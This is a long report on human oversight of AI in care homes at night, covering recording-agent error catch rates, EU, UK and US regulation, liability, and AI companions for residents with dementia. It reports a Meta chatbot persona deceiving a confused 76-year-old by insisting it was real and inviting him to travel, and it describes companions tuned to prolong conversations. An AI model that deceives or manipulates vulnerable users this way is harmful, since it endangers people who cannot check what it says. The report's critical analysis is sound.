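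The calculation treats the error rate and the catch rate as independent, which they probably aren't. At 1 error in 200, there would be no false entry for the worker to find on about 40% of nights. If a better agent made half as many errors, the worker would rarely see one and might relax until she caught only 40% of them. About eight a month would still be left in the record, so residents would be no safer even though the provider had paid for a more accurate agent.

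Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, also multiplies the AI's error rate by how far the nurse relies on it. If the AI is right 99.5% of the time, Tajima's formula implies that a novice on a complex task would catch about 3% of its errors, and a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task about 43%. These figures are too unreliable to plan with, because the data come from people recruited online to guess the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima assumed values for the effects of experience and complexity.

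Reviewers with a high catch rate can also reject correct work. The pharmacists working alone rejected 5.4% of the correctly filled bottles. At that rate, a night worker would delete nine or ten true entries a night, more than ten times the number of false entries the agent had made. Some of those deletions could lead to a double dose.

To find the real catch rate in care homes, researchers would have to compare the approved record with an independent check, such as a tablet count or an observer on the medicines round. If the true rate is near 70%, they would need about 80 errors to measure it to within ten percentage points, which would take about 90 nights in one home with this agent. To measure it to within five points, they would need about 320 errors, which would take nearly a year. Because workers will differ, it would be better to study several homes for a shorter time than one home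 for a long time.

Planting errors would be quicker, but a resident could miss her tablet if a false "given" entry planted in a live record wasn't removed in time. Reviewers who keep meeting planted errors will also stay more alert than they would on an ordinary night. The study should test the people who do the job, including nursing assistants, during the hours they normally do it. It should also count false rejections and repeat the measurement after several months, because the catch rate may be highest in the first week with a new agent.

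## What law and regulators require of care providers

A European Union law lists what a person overseeing an AI system must be able to do, but much of the software used in elder care falls outside that part of the law. The UK has no law specific to AI, so care providers work from data protection law, general care regulations and several sets of official advice. American rules vary by state and differ between nursing homes and assisted living.

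### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for uses it classes as high-risk, and imposes much lighter requirements on other uses. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it, so a care provider is normally a deployer.

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the developer of a high-risk system, who has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to:

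- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Most of this list corresponds to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of epistemic access and causal power. The item on automation bias is weaker than the others because knowing about the bias does not reliably prevent it. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch.

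Article 26 requires the care provider to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A home that named a nursing assistant as overseer but did not let her correct an entry would break this rule, because she would lack authority. The care provider must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell staff before using a high-risk system at work. If the care provider has reason to think the system endangers people, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

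Neither article specifies where the overseer must be or how quickly she must respond. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A manager on the phone might therefore be enough for a rota change but not for a resident leaving the building at night. This is an interpretation, and a care provider could argue for a looser one.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans selling or using AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers every AI system, high-risk or not, and applies even if nobody intended the distortion. Suppose an AI companion is tuned to keep conversations going, and a resident with dementia starts missing meals because it keeps persuading her to stay and talk.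 If she loses a dangerous amount of weight, both the developer and the home could be in breach. A single piece of bad advice probably would not count, because a wrong answer does not in itself exploit her dementia. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late, but it kept most of the other dates. The transparency duties have generally applied since August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the postponement does not cover systems that interact directly with people.

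| Start date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | No exploiting of vulnerable people; support for staff to understand AI |
| 2 August 2026 | People must know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including some management of workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices |

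In December 2026, therefore, no care home in the EU yet has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26. A high-risk system already on the market before the rules begin to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which would affect a council-run home. A private home could keep using an old scheduler indefinitely without complying, as long as no update significantly changes its design.

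The European Union also relaxed the training duty. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI well enough. Under the new text, they must support staff in developing that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. A home could meet this duty with a short course and still leave an agency worker on her first night unsure how to stop the recording agent.

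### Which systems count as high-risk

A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. In a care home, the scheduler is the most likely of the three systems to qualify.

**Scheduling systems.** National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the uses whose duties now start in December 2027. Annex III covers rota software only if it uses AI to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or to monitor and evaluate workers. This would include a scheduler that learns which workers rarely refuse late calls and sends them more. A scheduler that fills gaps using only availability and required certificates is probably not covered, although "characteristics"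 is a broad word. The European Commission's guidance on classification may settle this, but it was still a draft when the law firm Paul Weiss described it in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

A developer can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only prepares a decision for a person, for example by drafting a rota. That argument fails if the software profiles individual workers. If a scheduling system is high-risk, a care home that provides a public service would probably have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

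The scheduler that sent the medicines-trained worker across town may or may not meet this test, which depends on how the software chooses a worker, not on what happens to the 60 residents she leaves behind.

**Medication-recording agents.** Annex III does not mention care records, but a recording agent could still be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Software can be a medical device if it interprets a patient's data to guide treatment, but generally not if it only stores what happened. An agent that only records a tablet as "given" is probably not high-risk. If it also told the worker to withhold the tablet because of a low blood pressure reading, it would probably be high-risk from August 2028.

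The 2026 amendments do not bring the simpler agent into scope. They exclude AI used only for convenience, automation or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A false medication entry could do that, but the definition matters only for AI inside a product that the listed laws already cover, and ordinary record-keeping software is not such a product.

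Under the EU AI Act, a conversational companion is not high-risk merely because a frail person relies on it. Annex III does include emotion recognition from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion that detects sadness from a resident's voice would count, but one that infers it from her words would not, even though both might use it to decide whether to alert a worker. For robots, the amendments moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few articles of the Act apply directly, and Article 14, on human oversight, is not one of them. The EU intends to add equivalent requirements to machinery law later.

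Most night-time systems in elder care may therefore be subject to only three current duties under the Act. They must not exploit residents, staff who operate them must have some support in understanding AI, and AI companions must make clear that they are not human. The last duty is harder to meet when a resident has dementia and may not remember being told.

### UK data protection law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on decisions that software makes about people. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If the decision is also significant, meaning that it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, the organisation must tell that person about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask.

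The Act does not define meaningful involvement in detail. It requires organisations to consider how far profiling led to the decision, and lets ministers add to the definition by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has long advised that a reviewer should have the authority and competence to overrule the software, and should weigh its recommendation rather than routinely apply it. *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) warned in August that the ICO was reviewing its AI guidance because of the new Act, so details may change.

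The ICO's test of meaningful human involvement may not apply to a worker who approves medication entries, because recording a dose is not obviously a decision about the resident. If it does apply, a worker who approves 180 entries at 20 seconds each would hardly meet it. Data protection law separately requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and this covers a false entry whether or not anyone approved it.

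A clearer case would be software that stops a resident's night checks on its own because her sensor readings look stable. If nobody reviews the decision, it is probably both significant and solely automated, and it uses her health data. The Act allows such decisions only with her explicit consent, or where a contract or law calls for them and there is a substantial public interest. Consent is difficult if she lacks the mental capacity to give it.

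The new Act gives employers more freedom to automate decisions about workers than the old rules did. An employer can usually let an AI scheduler make significant decisions by itself if the safeguards are in place and the scheduler doesn't use health data or other sensitive information. A worker sent across town at 2 a.m. might be entitled to have a person reconsider the decision if the change affects her seriously enough. The residents have no such right, because the decision was about the worker.

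### English care regulations

Residents get their main protection from the regulations that every registered care provider in England must follow, made in 2014 and written without AI in mind. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects and rates providers against them. In CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, a statement updated on 21 May 2026, it picks out five as relevant to AI:

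| Regulation | What it means for AI, with an example |
|---|---|
| 9, person-centred care | Residents get the information they need to choose, such as whether to have a companion |
| 10, dignity and respect | A microphone in a bedroom must not intrude on privacy |
| 11, consent | Staff asking for consent must understand what they are asking about |
| 12, safe care and treatment | Equipment, including AI, must be safe |
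| 17, good governance | The provider manages risks and monitors what the AI produces |

Regulation 17 also requires an accurate, complete and up-to-date record of each person's care. If a recording agent logs a tablet as given when it is still in the trolley, the record is wrong, and the care provider is responsible for keeping it accurate. Under regulation 12, a provider can be prosecuted if unsafe care causes avoidable harm, but it has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

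CQC then lists principles that it says providers must follow when they use AI, two of which concern oversight. AI may enhance human decision-making but not replace it, and providers should continuously monitor and evaluate its outputs and processes. Read literally, the first principle would forbid scheduling software from changing a night rota by itself, because that would replace a manager's decision. CQC probably had less autonomous tools in mind, since its examples are mostly chatbots, sensors, and tools for note-writing and planning. It has not explained whether software can do the continuous monitoring, or who should do it at night.

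The principles are CQC's interpretation of the law, not law themselves, so an inspector who wanted to take action over an unsupervised agent would have to show a breach of one of the underlying regulations. A home cannot rely on CQC's approval of a product, because CQC does not assess or approve particular technologies. CQC is still working out how AI affects the way it registers, inspects and enforces, and may produce guidance for particular kinds of provider.

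CQC requires human oversight of AI, but it also lists the heavier workload from that oversight among the risks of AI.

### Official advice in England and Scotland

In its September 2026 guidance for care providers, the Department of Health and Social Care says that care staff must review any care plan AI helped to write for accuracy. It also recommends acoustic monitoring at night, because alerts can reduce the need for checks that wake residents. With fewer checks, the home depends more on the sensor to detect trouble.

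The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) is non-statutory, so it creates no legal duties of its own. The department published it jointly with the health department on 20 November. It is mainly for local authorities, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), it covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight.

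Ministers presented it mainly as a way to save time on paperwork. The announcement's examples include transcribing notes, translating and searching case histories, and it reports that a pilot in Swindon cut social workers' administrative time by 63%. A social worker who reads an AI summary in an office can check it before acting on it. These examples give a care home manager little help in deciding what an AI agent may do while she is asleep.

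Scotland's interim guidance is a letter addressed to NHS boards, council chief executives and other public-sector leaders, but not to private care homes. McLaughlin and colleagues encourage every organisation to have an AI oversight group with a mix of expertise, to assess risk continuously, and to involve trade unions early. They want human oversight of decisions that affect people, and AI that supports professional judgement without replacing it. For software that turns speech into notes, they advise organisations to understand what it can do and to check whether any feature makes it a medical device. A care home would have reason to make this check if an update added a dosing feature to its recording agent.

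A care provider can depart from this kind of advice without breaking the law. But a court deciding whether the provider took reasonable care, or an inspector deciding whether it managed risk properly, may well ask for its reasons.

*Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) describes a survey of 26 care leaders by the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Care England and two other organisations. Respondents named unclear and inconsistent expectations about governance as the greatest obstacle to using AI well. Most used AI daily and felt somewhat or very confident with it, despite little formal training. Many had written their own policies, and did not feel that regulators and commissioners (the public bodies that pay for care) were helping them. They also had the new task of checking AI output for accuracy, bias and missing information.

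The survey had only 26 respondents, and Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders’ experiences of using AI published* describes it as a qualitative study, so it cannot show how common these views are. Care England represents care providers, who have an interest in clearer rules and more support. The survey also came out before the November guidance. Still, the complaint is easy to believe because CQC tells providers to monitor AI continuously without defining what that involves.

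### Nursing homes and assisted living in the US

Federal standards require American nursing homes that take money from Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, to keep complete and accurate records and provide enough supervision to prevent accidents. The standards were not written for AI, so a false entry by an AI agent that keeps records counts as an inaccurate record, and the home is responsible for it. A separate federal rule, in effect since May 2025, requires health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by software that supports patient care decisions. It covers discrimination by age and disability but does not require anyone to monitor the software at night.

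Assisted living has no comparable set of federal care standards. States license these communities, and the rules on staff, medicines and records differ by state.

State laws on AI in health care apply unevenly to nursing homes and assisted living. California requires health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to disclose this and explain how to reach a human. The law covers nursing homes, which California licenses as health facilities, but not assisted living communities, which have a different licence. Messages are exempt if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed them. This gives nursing homes some reason to have a professional review each message, though the law includes no check on how carefully the professional reads it.

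Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell people receiving health care when AI is used in their treatment or service. Providers can instead tell a person's representative, such as a daughter with legal authority, which is sensible for residents with dementia. But the Californian and Texan laws both rely on disclosure, and knowing that an AI system is in use does not help a resident who is alone with it and cannot judge what it does. Some states also regulate companion chatbots, mainly by placing duties on their developers.

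### Who answers when AI causes harm

If a care home resident in England misses her heart tablet and goes to hospital, a family seeking compensation would normally start with the care provider. The provider owes her a duty of care, is registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), and signed the contract for the AI agent that keeps the records. CQC can take action against the provider but has no similar power over the software company.

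The home might then try to recover its costs from the developer. English law does not let a company use a contract to escape a claim for death or injury caused by its own negligence, but two businesses can agree who ultimately bears the cost. A software contract may limit what the developer pays or require the customer to reimburse it. If, for example, the family receives £40,000 and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees of £6,000, the home or its insurer pays the remaining £34,000, even if the fault was entirely in the software.

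In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticised arrangements of this kind. It found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and fewer resources and are not well placed to spot the risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and it called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and organisations that use AI, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

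These are proposals, which the committee cannot make law by itself. On 18 November 2026, a second parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, still included liability and redress among the gaps in UK rules.

In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness argued that liability under current legislation is the same whether a product uses AI or an older statistical method. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, that tries to explain how the law of England and Wales applies to unintended harm. The statement is not binding, but courts may find it useful. A family is more likely to have difficulty with proof than with the law itself. They would need to find out whether the agent misheard, the home configured it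 badly, or the worker had no time to check, and the developer may hold most of the evidence.

The committee's principle divides responsibility between developers and care homes. Only a developer can stop its agent from confusing "due" with "given", but the developer cannot know that the home has one medicines-trained worker at night, or that she has 180 entries to approve. Those are the home's choices, and the home is best able to change them.

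EU law gives developers another way to avoid responsibility. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes on the developer's duties for it. For example, a manager might connect a general chatbot to the rota and tell it to assign shifts according to how reliable each worker has been. Her care provider would then be responsible for technical documentation, risk management and design for human oversight, which a small home could hardly manage. The EU now requires the original developer to help by sharing documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails. This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly stated that its product is not to be made into a high-risk system, so a line in the terms of use may be enough to avoid it.

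Injured residents in the EU should soon have a stronger claim against developers. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A resident would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The developer cannot exclude this liability by contract. In the UK, it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the equivalent 1987 law.

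British care providers therefore depend heavily on the contract terms they can negotiate. McLaughlin and colleagues tell Scottish organisations to consider contractual liability fully before they use note-writing AI. A home could ask the developer to disclose known errors, give notice before updates, hand over logs after an incident, and pay for harm caused by software faults. A large chain may get such terms, but a single home with 60 residents will more often have to accept the standard contract or do without the product.

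## Companions and residents who cannot supervise them

The only person overseeing a consumer chatbot is usually its user. The developer shows a notice that answers may be wrong and leaves the user to doubt them, look them up or close the app. To catch a false statement, the user has to know or remember the fact it contradicts and act on the doubt before forgetting it, and dementia weakens all of these abilities.

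Tiredness, an infection or a new medicine can change how clearly a resident thinks within a day, so she may handle an AI companion well at 11 a.m. and badly at 2 a.m. A successful daytime demonstration is therefore weak evidence that she can handle it at night.

Warnings help less than their designers might hope. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used conversational AI. One woman described stopping when a message told her to leave a matter to her family, even though she didn't fully understand it. That may have kept her safe, but a person who obeys a warning she doesn't understand may also obey bad advice.

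### What consent can mean

Mental capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to presume that an adult has capacity, to help her decide, and not to treat an unwise choice as proof that she lacks it. She needs to remember the relevant information only long enough to decide. A resident who agrees to a companion after lunch and forgets the conversation by supper may still have given valid consent.

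Placing an AI companion in a resident's room involves at least three decisions: whether she wants its company, whether it may record and remember what she says, and with whom it may share that information. She may be able to make the first decision but not the others, so one signature on the day she moves in is a poor way to settle all three.

If she lacks capacity for one of these decisions, whoever makes it must act in her best interests and consider her past and present wishes. Even her daughter cannot consent for her without legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which takes effect only once her mother lacks capacity for the decision.

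Consent also has to continue through the evening. If a resident turns the robot to the wall or asks who is in her room, staff should treat that as a refusal and switch it off, whatever the consent form says. This matters most with companions that start conversations themselves. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) cites research in which older people wanted to be able to disable such features and turn the whole system off.

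### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, set out to visit a young woman in New York who was actually a chatbot persona called Big sis Billie. Meta had created the persona and offered it through Facebook Messenger as a general consumer chatbot, not a care product. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters that August in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with the family.

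Wongbandue had never regained his full mental focus after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

The exchange was about a thousand words long. It opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the persona's name, beside a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot said it had romantic feelings for him and suggested a trip to meet him, and he offered to visit instead. When he asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, it answered "I'm REAL", and it later gave him a street address and a door code.

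On 25 March his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going. His wife took him on an errand to distract him, then hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He left at 8:45 p.m., fell near a university car park about half an hour later, and died on 28 March. Meta declined to comment on his death. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025), the chatbot's messages reportedly contributed to his decision to travel.

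His family were with him for much of that day and knew something was wrong, but they lacked epistemic access because they found the messages only after his fall. His wife had guessed that someone was luring him to the city to rob him. Night staff who don't know what a companion has told a resident would be in much the same position.

Several safeguards could have intervened, at different moments:

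| Moment | Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Bar the chatbot from claiming to be human or proposing to meet | No invitation and no address |
| He mentions his stroke and confusion | End the romance and use plain language | Might have ended the plan before it formed |
| He asks if Billie is real | Answer that it is a computer program | His daughter thinks this would probably have deterred him |
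| The chatbot gives an address | Alert a relative he has chosen | The family learn what they are arguing against |
| He packs to leave | A relative reads the messages | A last chance to show him that Billie was software |

The first of these is the most dependable because it does not depend on anyone being awake or understanding the situation. Meta's internal standards, which Horwitz saw, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children, but as of August 2025 it had not changed those that allowed romance with adults.

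### Bad advice, attachment and unheard distress

A false belief and a dangerous plan combined in Wongbandue's case. A companion can also do harm without inviting anyone anywhere.

Companions can give bad health advice. Meta's standards did not require chatbots to be accurate, and listed as acceptable an answer saying that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals. Other developers deliberately make their systems vague. When a man in Meng and colleagues' study asked whether his dizziness was serious, the system answered that there could be many causes and that he should contact a doctor. This made him trust it more, but another man complained that he sometimes wanted only a general idea. Neither kind of answer is much use to a resident who is dizzy at 2 a.m. and needs the companion to call a worker.

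A resident may not understand her companion's official purpose. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* describes ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people, as a consumer device that is not meant to detect, diagnose or treat illness. But ElliQ also gives health reminders, and a resident who hears them every morning has some reason to tell it about her chest pain too.

Attachment is harder to judge. One woman told Meng and colleagues that she sometimes didn't want to stop talking to the system because it felt like company. That may be good for someone who would otherwise be alone, but it harms her if she stops seeing people, or if the care provider cancels the contract and she loses what she regards as a friend. A physician in the study feared that AI would weaken relationships that were already fragile, but the study did not show that this had happened.

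A frightened resident may also feel that telling the companion means she has alerted someone. If it only comforts her, she may not press her call bell, and nothing will seem wrong to staff. This risk is plausible but has not been measured. Designers can easily create it by building a companion that soothes residents but has no way to call anyone.

### Evidence on companions made for older people

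The published figures on loneliness are encouraging, but most come from people with an interest in the product. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), a news item from an industry association, reports on a year-long pilot that the state's Office for the Aging and the robot's maker, Intuition Robotics, ran with more than 800 New Yorkers. The 95% could be the fall in average loneliness or the share of users who felt any improvement, which would be very different results.

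*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites a smaller study in which 173 people used ElliQ over 30 days and 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with it. This appears to be the study that a researcher told The Robot Report was run mainly by ElliQ's maker, with 15 government organisations. The users' answers cannot show how they would have felt without the robot. Some were annoyed when ElliQ spoke first, and other studies record complaints that it talked too much or was intrusive or patronising. The maker also updates the software every three or four weeks, so the robot may behave differently two months after a home tests it.

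A better design compares users with similar people who are still waiting for a robot. Veeva's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults* lists a randomised ElliQ trial of this type, for older people living alone. Such comparisons are scarce. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review, includes only five studies of AI or robots: one of a voice assistant, one case study of a humanoid robot and three of robotic pets. All five reported less loneliness, but the pet studies don't test the risk of a companion telling someone that it is real and waiting in New York, because robotic pets can't make such claims.

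The humanoid robot Abi has gone from supervised visits to staying full-time in Melbourne aged care homes. The Weekly SOURCE's *The new weekly visitor to an inner-city Melbourne aged care home* describes Abi visiting for two or three hours a week with a member of the maker's team. *Mecwacare expands Genesis Abi robot rollout for aged care homes* (Watson, 2025) describes a model with an autonomous mode. According to *Australia's largest rollout of humanoid companion robots transforms aged care* (2026), a joint announcement by the care provider mecwacare and the maker, mecwacare had 22 of the robots in its homes full-time by April 2026, for more than 1,500 residents.

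There are about 68 residents per robot. If each robot talked to one resident at a time for 12 hours a day, each resident would get about 11 minutes a day, so group sessions probably account for much of the contact. After a trial in two homes, mecwacare reported that residents bonded quickly with Abi and that many likened it to a grandchild. However, mecwacare bought the robots, and its report had no comparison group. Good results from visits with an employee in the room are also weak evidence of how a resident would fare alone with the robot at night.

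UC Davis Health (2026) announced that nursing researchers would observe Abi in memory support at a home in Carmichael, California. Their observations may provide more independent evidence. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) finds that no datasets follow older people's use of AI tools over time, so researchers cannot yet tell whether a companion that cheers someone up for a month still does so after two years of cognitive decline.

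### Handing decisions to a caregiver

If a resident can't supervise her companion, someone else can take over part of the job. Meng and colleagues identified five mechanisms by which existing systems protect or support people with cognitive impairment:

| Mechanism | What the system does | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Limits answers, expresses doubt, refuses risky requests | May be too vague to help |
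| Human oversight embedding | Brings in a relative, carer or clinician before the user acts | Takes decisions from people who could make them |
| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Asks questions and gives hints so that the user works through a task | Tires people out |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Limits long chats and suggests other people or activities | Needs other people to be available |
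| Risk transparency and control | Gives warnings and recording notices, and offers settings | The user may not understand them |

The systems involved caregivers in several ways. One told a man to show its answer to his daughter before acting on it. Some health apps sent abnormal readings straight to caregivers. In the strictest example, the system required face recognition from a second person before a man could change the time of a reminder.

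People with mild impairment often felt demoted by the accessibility features. One man said he was an adult and should have his own dignity. Another participant, who faced extra steps, other people's approval, limits on chatting and restricted information all at once, called the features themselves big barriers. There were almost no such complaints when impairment was severe, and caregivers often pressed the buttons and told the person what to do.

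According to the study, a resident's silence should not be taken as a sign that the companion is working well. She may stop objecting because she accepts the arrangement, or because she can no longer recognise or explain what bothers her. A home that judges its companion by whether relatives are satisfied would miss the difference.

The study is useful for finding problems but cannot show which mechanism prevents the most harm. Researchers spoke directly to 31 of the 45 people, all with mild or moderate impairment. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, they relied on doctors or relatives. Only 12 of the 45 used a system designed for companionship. People described past use from memory, and nobody compared accident rates.

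Meng and colleagues recommend adjusting protection to the person and the moment, partly based on signs such as slow replies or visible frustration. This is appealing for a resident whose capacity fluctuates, but slow replies at 2 a.m. could equally mean she is sleepy. It would be safer to start by having staff agree with her during the day which decisions need a second person, and review the list as her condition changes.

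A more basic limit of caregiver confirmation at night is that it can block only actions the software carries out, such as changing a reminder or making a purchase. A resident can put on her coat and start walking without the companion's permission, so somebody has to come to her in person.

### Companion laws in New York and California

New York has regulated AI companions since November 2025. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines them as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A proactive companion in a bedroom probably meets all three conditions, but one that speaks only when spoken to may not.

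The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day), and every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. A lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* argued that the reminder interrupts users' growing feelings for the machine. That argument assumes the user remembers the reminder, but a resident who forgets it within ten minutes could believe for almost three hours that she is talking to her sister.

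California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Few reasonable people would mistake a tabletop robot for a human, so its operator may not have to give notice even to a resident who believes it is one.

Both states also require a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services such as the 988 hotline. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* sets out New York's requirement. Neither state requires the protocol to alert a worker in the building.

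The strongest new protections are for children. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that bans companion chatbots from flattering under-18s, encouraging them to be secretive or suggesting to them that the chatbots are real people (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). California's new Adam's Law will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human or simulating romantic interest in a child (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). These laws would not have covered Wongbandue, who needed the same protections but was 76.

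*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. Adults may therefore benefit indirectly, but care home residents are unlikely to, because a company that sells only to care homes can easily establish that its users are adults.

These duties may well apply to a care home. New York's definition of an operator includes a business that "provides" an AI companion to a user, and California's covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the California law as affecting more than developers. A home that puts a companion in a resident's room fits the ordinary meaning of both definitions, although it could argue that the developer is the real operator. Who counts as the operator matters in California, where an injured person can sue for at least $1,000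 per violation. A home should specify in its contract who issues the notices and runs the crisis protocol, and arrange for alerts to reach its own staff.

### The resident who is leaving to meet her husband

If a resident tells her AI companion at 2 a.m. that she is going to meet her husband, who has died, she may be heading for the front door, thinking of suicide or half asleep. A filter designed to detect talk of suicide would probably miss this because she mentions neither death nor harm.

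The companion should alert a worker in the building before trying to find out which meaning is right. Someone needs to see the resident promptly under the first two meanings, and under the third a worker loses only the time a short visit takes. Suppose she needs four minutes to find her coat and reach the front door, and the nearest worker needs two minutes to get there. That leaves two minutes for the worker to notice the alert and set off. If the companion first asks three questions, and each question and answer takes 30 seconds, only 30 seconds remain. The companion should therefore send the alert within a few seconds, with the resident's exact words and her room number.

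The first call should go to the two night workers, since they can reach the resident. Her daughter and the manager are asleep elsewhere, and a crisis line can't see whether she is wearing her coat. If neither worker responds in time, the care home should follow its escalation procedure. In a private home, the first call has to go to whoever can arrive soonest, and the care provider must decide who that is before leaving the resident alone with the companion.

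Meanwhile, the companion should keep her company without lying. Telling her that her husband is dead could upset her as if she were hearing it for the first time, while saying he is waiting would encourage the plan. It could say, "You're thinking about Tom. I'm asking Rosa to come and sit with you. What was he like?" This lets her know that someone is coming and gives her a reason to stay. If she asks whether he is dead, the companion should leave that conversation to Rosa, who can see her face.

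Once the alert is out, the companion can ask the resident directly whether she is going outside or thinking of ending her life, and pass on her answer. It should not cancel the alert just because she says she is fine. Nobody has tested this script with residents, so a home should try it during the day, with staff beside them, before relying on it at night.

Some residents will say something like this every evening. Sending a worker each time may teach staff to ignore the alert, so a manager who knows the resident might decide that on ordinary nights the alert should go out only if the resident also leaves her bed. A person should make and record that decision, because if the companion learned to stay quiet after tired workers kept dismissing its alerts, nobody would be responsible for the same change.

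### A fall she wants kept from her daughter

Another resident has mental capacity. She slips in her bathroom, gets up by herself, and asks her companion not to tell her daughter, who would only start talking about a nursing home again.

The case for confidentiality starts with the fact that the information is the resident's own. An adult with capacity may decide what her family knows, even if the decision seems unwise. Meng and colleagues mention the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. In research that An cites, older people wanted control over what systems share about them, particularly with healthcare providers, and one wanted voice assistants to describe her as a happy person.

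Confidentiality can also make her safer. A man who saw a recording notice told Meng and colleagues that he didn't dare to say everything. If this resident learns that whatever she admits gets back to her daughter, she may stop mentioning falls, and then nobody will know about the next one.

The argument for disclosing a fall is that it may be more serious than the resident realises. If she hit her head while taking a blood thinner, she may feel well for hours before becoming seriously ill. The injury may also affect her judgement, including her decision that nobody needs to know. A daughter who visits every week might connect the fall with two earlier ones that staff on different shifts have forgotten.

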